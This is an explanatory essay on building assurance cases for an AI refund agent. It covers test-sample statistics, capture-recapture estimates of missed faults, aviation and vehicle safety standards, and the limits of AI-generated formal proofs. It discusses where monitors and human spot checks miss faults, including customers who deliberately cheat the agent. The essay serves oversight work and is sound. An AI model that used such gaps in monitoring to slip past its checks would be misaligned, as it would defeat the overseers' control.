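The claims need separate evidence because good results for one can hide a failure in another. If the shop tests its rules on a copy of the database from a quiet day, every scenario may give the right result even though the live database is out of date during a sale. If a claim fails, the project doesn't always have to end, because the shop can narrow the system's stated use, for instance by handing refunds back to staff on sale days.

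The list of requirements left out of the rules is easy to neglect because a prover doesn't produce it. In LeanGuard's tests, agents sometimes transferred customers too early, and no rule covered this. For the medical agent, code could enforce 34 of the 57 requirements in scope. A hospital would need other safeguards for the remaining 23, such as taking a tool away from the agent or having staff read a sample of its conversations.

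An assurance case can also become a formality that approves a decision somebody has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Greenblatt has argued that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, if work on it starts early and continues until the system is retired. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its design, not only through test flights. The shop should likewise start its case when it chooses which records the monitor can read, since that choice determines whether a rule can refer to earlier refunds.

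### How much do 300 clean scenarios show?

The shop tests its rules on 300 past refund requests, drawn at random, each with the full history of its order. Someone who handles refunds decides what should have happened in each case, without seeing the monitor's verdict. A case counts as a mismatch if that person's decision differs from the verdict. Suppose there are no mismatches.

If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance that n random scenarios contain no mismatch is

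(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 scenarios would be clean about 4.9% of the time, and less often if the rate were higher. A clean sample of 300 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of n scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenarios.

One mismatch in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. If the shop then corrects the rule, it needs a fresh sample, because it wrote the correction to fit a case in the old one.

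At 2,000 requests a week, an error rate of 1% would mean 20 wrong decisions a week, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one every five weeks. Establishing the stricter bound would take 30,000 requests, which is 15 weeks' worth. Judging them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, compared with 10 hours for the 300 requests needed to establish the 1% bound.

An overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most. If one request in 20 deserves a refusal, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of these. If the monitor stops all 15, the same formula shows only that it passes fewer than about 18% of the requests it should stop. To bring that figure below 1%, the shop needs about 300 requests that deserve a refusal. It could draw them at random from requests that staff refused in the past, although this would leave out any that staff wrongly approved.

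The calculation also assumes that the judge's answers are correct. If the judge makes the same mistake as the rule in half of the mismatches, those mismatches are not counted and the bound doubles to about 2%.

A random sample can miss a rare situation. Suppose that on one order in 1,000, several refunds together exceed the limit. A sample of 300 orders has a 74% chance of containing none of these. The 1% bound is still true, because the fault affects only 0.1% of orders, but customers can raise that rate. Once someone discovers that three $400 refunds go through, they can do it again and tell their friends. The shop therefore also needs testers who try to cheat the agent.

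### Scenarios that support no bound

The formula works only if the sample reflects how often each kind of case occurs in real use. When an employee picks scenarios by hand, nobody knows how likely each case was to be chosen. Cases the employee didn't think of had no chance, and faults are especially likely there because the people who wrote the rules may not have thought of them either. A specification could therefore succeed on three hundred hand-picked cases and still have a high mismatch rate on the rest.

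Scenarios that a tool generates from the rules have the same problem, and they can contain only the rules' own variables. If the rules have no variable for earlier refunds on an order, no generated scenario will include them. Both kinds of scenario are very good for finding faults. A refund of exactly $500 can expose an error that random sampling might take months to reach. But when these tests stop finding faults, the shop doesn't know how common the remaining ones are.

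A high score on a selected sample can be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Echo, a software security company, warns in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample. Unless we know how they were selected, the share of the 23,019 that are real could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the unreviewed ones are, to 99.2%, if all of them are.

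Before launch, customers have not used the agent, so the shop has no real interactions to sample. Records of requests to human staff are the nearest substitute, but customers may ask an AI agent for different things. The shop could run the agent alongside its staff for a few weeks, without letting it issue refunds, and draw scenarios from that period. A sample from January would still be weak evidence of what customers will ask for in December.

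### Faults that two reviewers both miss

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of faults in a set of rules from the faults that two people find separately.

Suppose Ana finds 12 faults and Ben finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. Ben has found 8 of Ana's 12, or two-thirds. If he has found two-thirds of all the faults, his 10 are two-thirds of the total, which is therefore

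12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different faults out of an estimated 15, so about one remains. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If they had found only 6 faults in common, the estimated total would be 20, with 4 still to find.

The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to notice the same things. Suppose there are 30 faults, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 11 faults, and 8.3 of these are found by both, so the formula gives a total of 14.6. Together they have found 13.7, so the estimate again suggests that about one fault remains, when about 16 do.

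Two copies of one AI model are likely to be correlated in this way, and so are two colleagues who wrote the rules together. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, provided that both reviewers read everything, but a low one is only weak reassurance. (If Ana and Ben each read mainly their own half of the rules, they share few faults and the estimate is too high.)

The shop can also test reviewers on known faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested AI reviewers on 21 old bugs in widely used software. Claude Mythos 5's code review found 11 of the bugs when the model had to infer from the code what rule the software was meant to obey, and 20 when researchers supplied the rule. Another method, in which the model wrote informal proofs of correctness, found 8 without the rule and all 21 with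 it.

Although these bugs were in programs rather than specifications, the result suggests that a review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence when the reviewers haven't been told what the rules are supposed to achieve. The scores may also overstate performance on new faults, because recent models had memorized most of the bugs made public in 2024 or earlier.

### How soon would the shop notice a change?

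Monitors on the assumptions can detect some changes, such as a late database. They won't detect that customers have started to use the agent in ways the rules don't handle, so the shop also needs people to check a random sample of its decisions after launch.

Suppose staff check 50 decisions a week, and a change in customers' behaviour raises the mismatch rate from almost nothing to 2%. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, in the first week and 95% within three weeks. After three weeks, the agent will have made about 120 wrong decisions. If that is too many, the shop can check more cases each week or lower the amount that the agent may refund. The shop can do this calculation before launch and include the result in the assurance case. The case should also name the person who can switch the agent off.

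### What standards require

Aviation has the most specific rules for formal proofs. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires developers to trace software requirements to those of the larger system and to report any without such a source to the people assessing the system's safety. DO-333, its supplement on formal methods, lets proofs replace some tests. If a developer translates a requirement into a formal language, a review or analysis must show that the formal version is a conservative representation of the original, meaning that proving it establishes at least what the original demands. The developer must also justify the assumptions behind each proof.

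ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken, for example because the specification left out a situation. It distinguishes hazardous scenarios the developers know about from those they don't. Developers have to reduce the risk from the known scenarios and produce evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They choose and justify the target for acceptable risk themselves.

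UL 4600 requires a full safety case for self-driving vehicles. It also requires "safety performance indicators", measurements that show when a claim in the case is false in service. An indicator for the safe-distance rule might count how often the car in front brakes harder than the rule assumes. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

The closest standard for a refund agent is ISO/IEC 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft technical specification meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Its definition of validation includes needs that users have not stated. It treats formal methods, simulation and evaluation as additions to testing, and doesn't prescribe one approach for every system.

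The draft also warns that the environment can change after deployment. Developers have tested self-driving cars mostly among human drivers, but the cars will meet each other more often as they become more common, and it may be hard to know in advance what the correct result of a test should be. Voting on the draft closed in September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee the following month.

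### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs. Anthropic published the proofs in October 2026, together with the conditions under which they hold.

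РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where a program can call a library, will not crash under the stated conditions. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

The proofs cover machine code for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of Linux. They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their library code in a single file. Anthropic emphasises that verified software may still have bugs, because each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions it states.

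Within those limits, the proofs can establish things that testing can't. Ordinary testing had missed one bug that appeared only when an image decoder received about 64 MB of data and had more than 2 GB of memory. A proof has to cover that combination, which a fuzzer would be very unlikely to find.

Publishing the conditions lets users see what they still have to check. The proofs don't cover the compilation of the library that runs on Arm processors, which most phones use, or programs that call the library from several threads at once. A decoder that turned every photograph grey would also satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes.

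People need to review the specifications and the models of the processor and Linux, but they don't have to read the proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, and Keles puts it at a billion.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, the messaging app. About 6.5 million lines of Lean rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the processor works, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The team also put two old bugs back into Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is evidence that the specifications reject at least some unwanted behaviour.

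Developers can also publish a warning about the weakest part of a guarantee. Anthropic's FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean description of the protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

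### Can a system be "formally verified"?

Some people object to calling a whole system "formally verified". Keles would say only that certain properties of the system are verified, and would list what the proof relies on and what it leaves unproved. He thinks the announcements about Signal and the 123 libraries did this well.

He reasons partly that anyone can check a bug report, whereas a proof is a claim about all cases, and an error in any trusted definition can undermine it. He also argues that some software has no single notion of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job, and a user interface to the car's seat, where comfort and taste matter and no formula determines what is right.

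The reporting on Signal supports his concern. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) refers to Signal's "core cryptographic protections". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proofs assume the low-level cryptography is sound and don't certify every app or phone. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* concluded that "Signal is safe", and ETV Bharat's headline extended the result to WhatsApp.

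Specialists can also disagree about what the label means. In February 2026, the company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which uses formal verification. Symbolic Software gives its account of the dispute in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that proofs can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. To do that, testers need to know which parts the proofs cover. Cryspen also began rewriting its documentation to make the limits clearer.

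Some evidence supports Cryspen's view of what proofs can do. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

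The label "verified" fits best when a system's specification describes everything the system does. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what the specification says for every input. Calling seL4 "verified" is much less misleading than using the word for a library that has only been proved not to crash. But Keles points out that well-known verified systems such as seL4 have had bugs.

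A narrower proof can still be valuable if its developers state which property it proves. The main property proved in category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* is that every transaction a blockchain network accepts can pay its fees when it runs. Metz describes a much broader goal in *Cyber Defence*. He writes that AI could in theory prove an application "bug-free", but that someone must first specify how the application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything.

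A complete specification is a realistic goal for an operating system's core, because engineers decide what the core should do. It isn't realistic for a refund agent that talks to customers, because much of what the shop wants from the conversation has no formal definition. Keles's advice suits such a system better. The shop could say it has proved that its monitor allows no refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above $500. It should add that the proof assumes the database lists every earlier refund on the order, and that it has proved nothing about what the agent tells customers.
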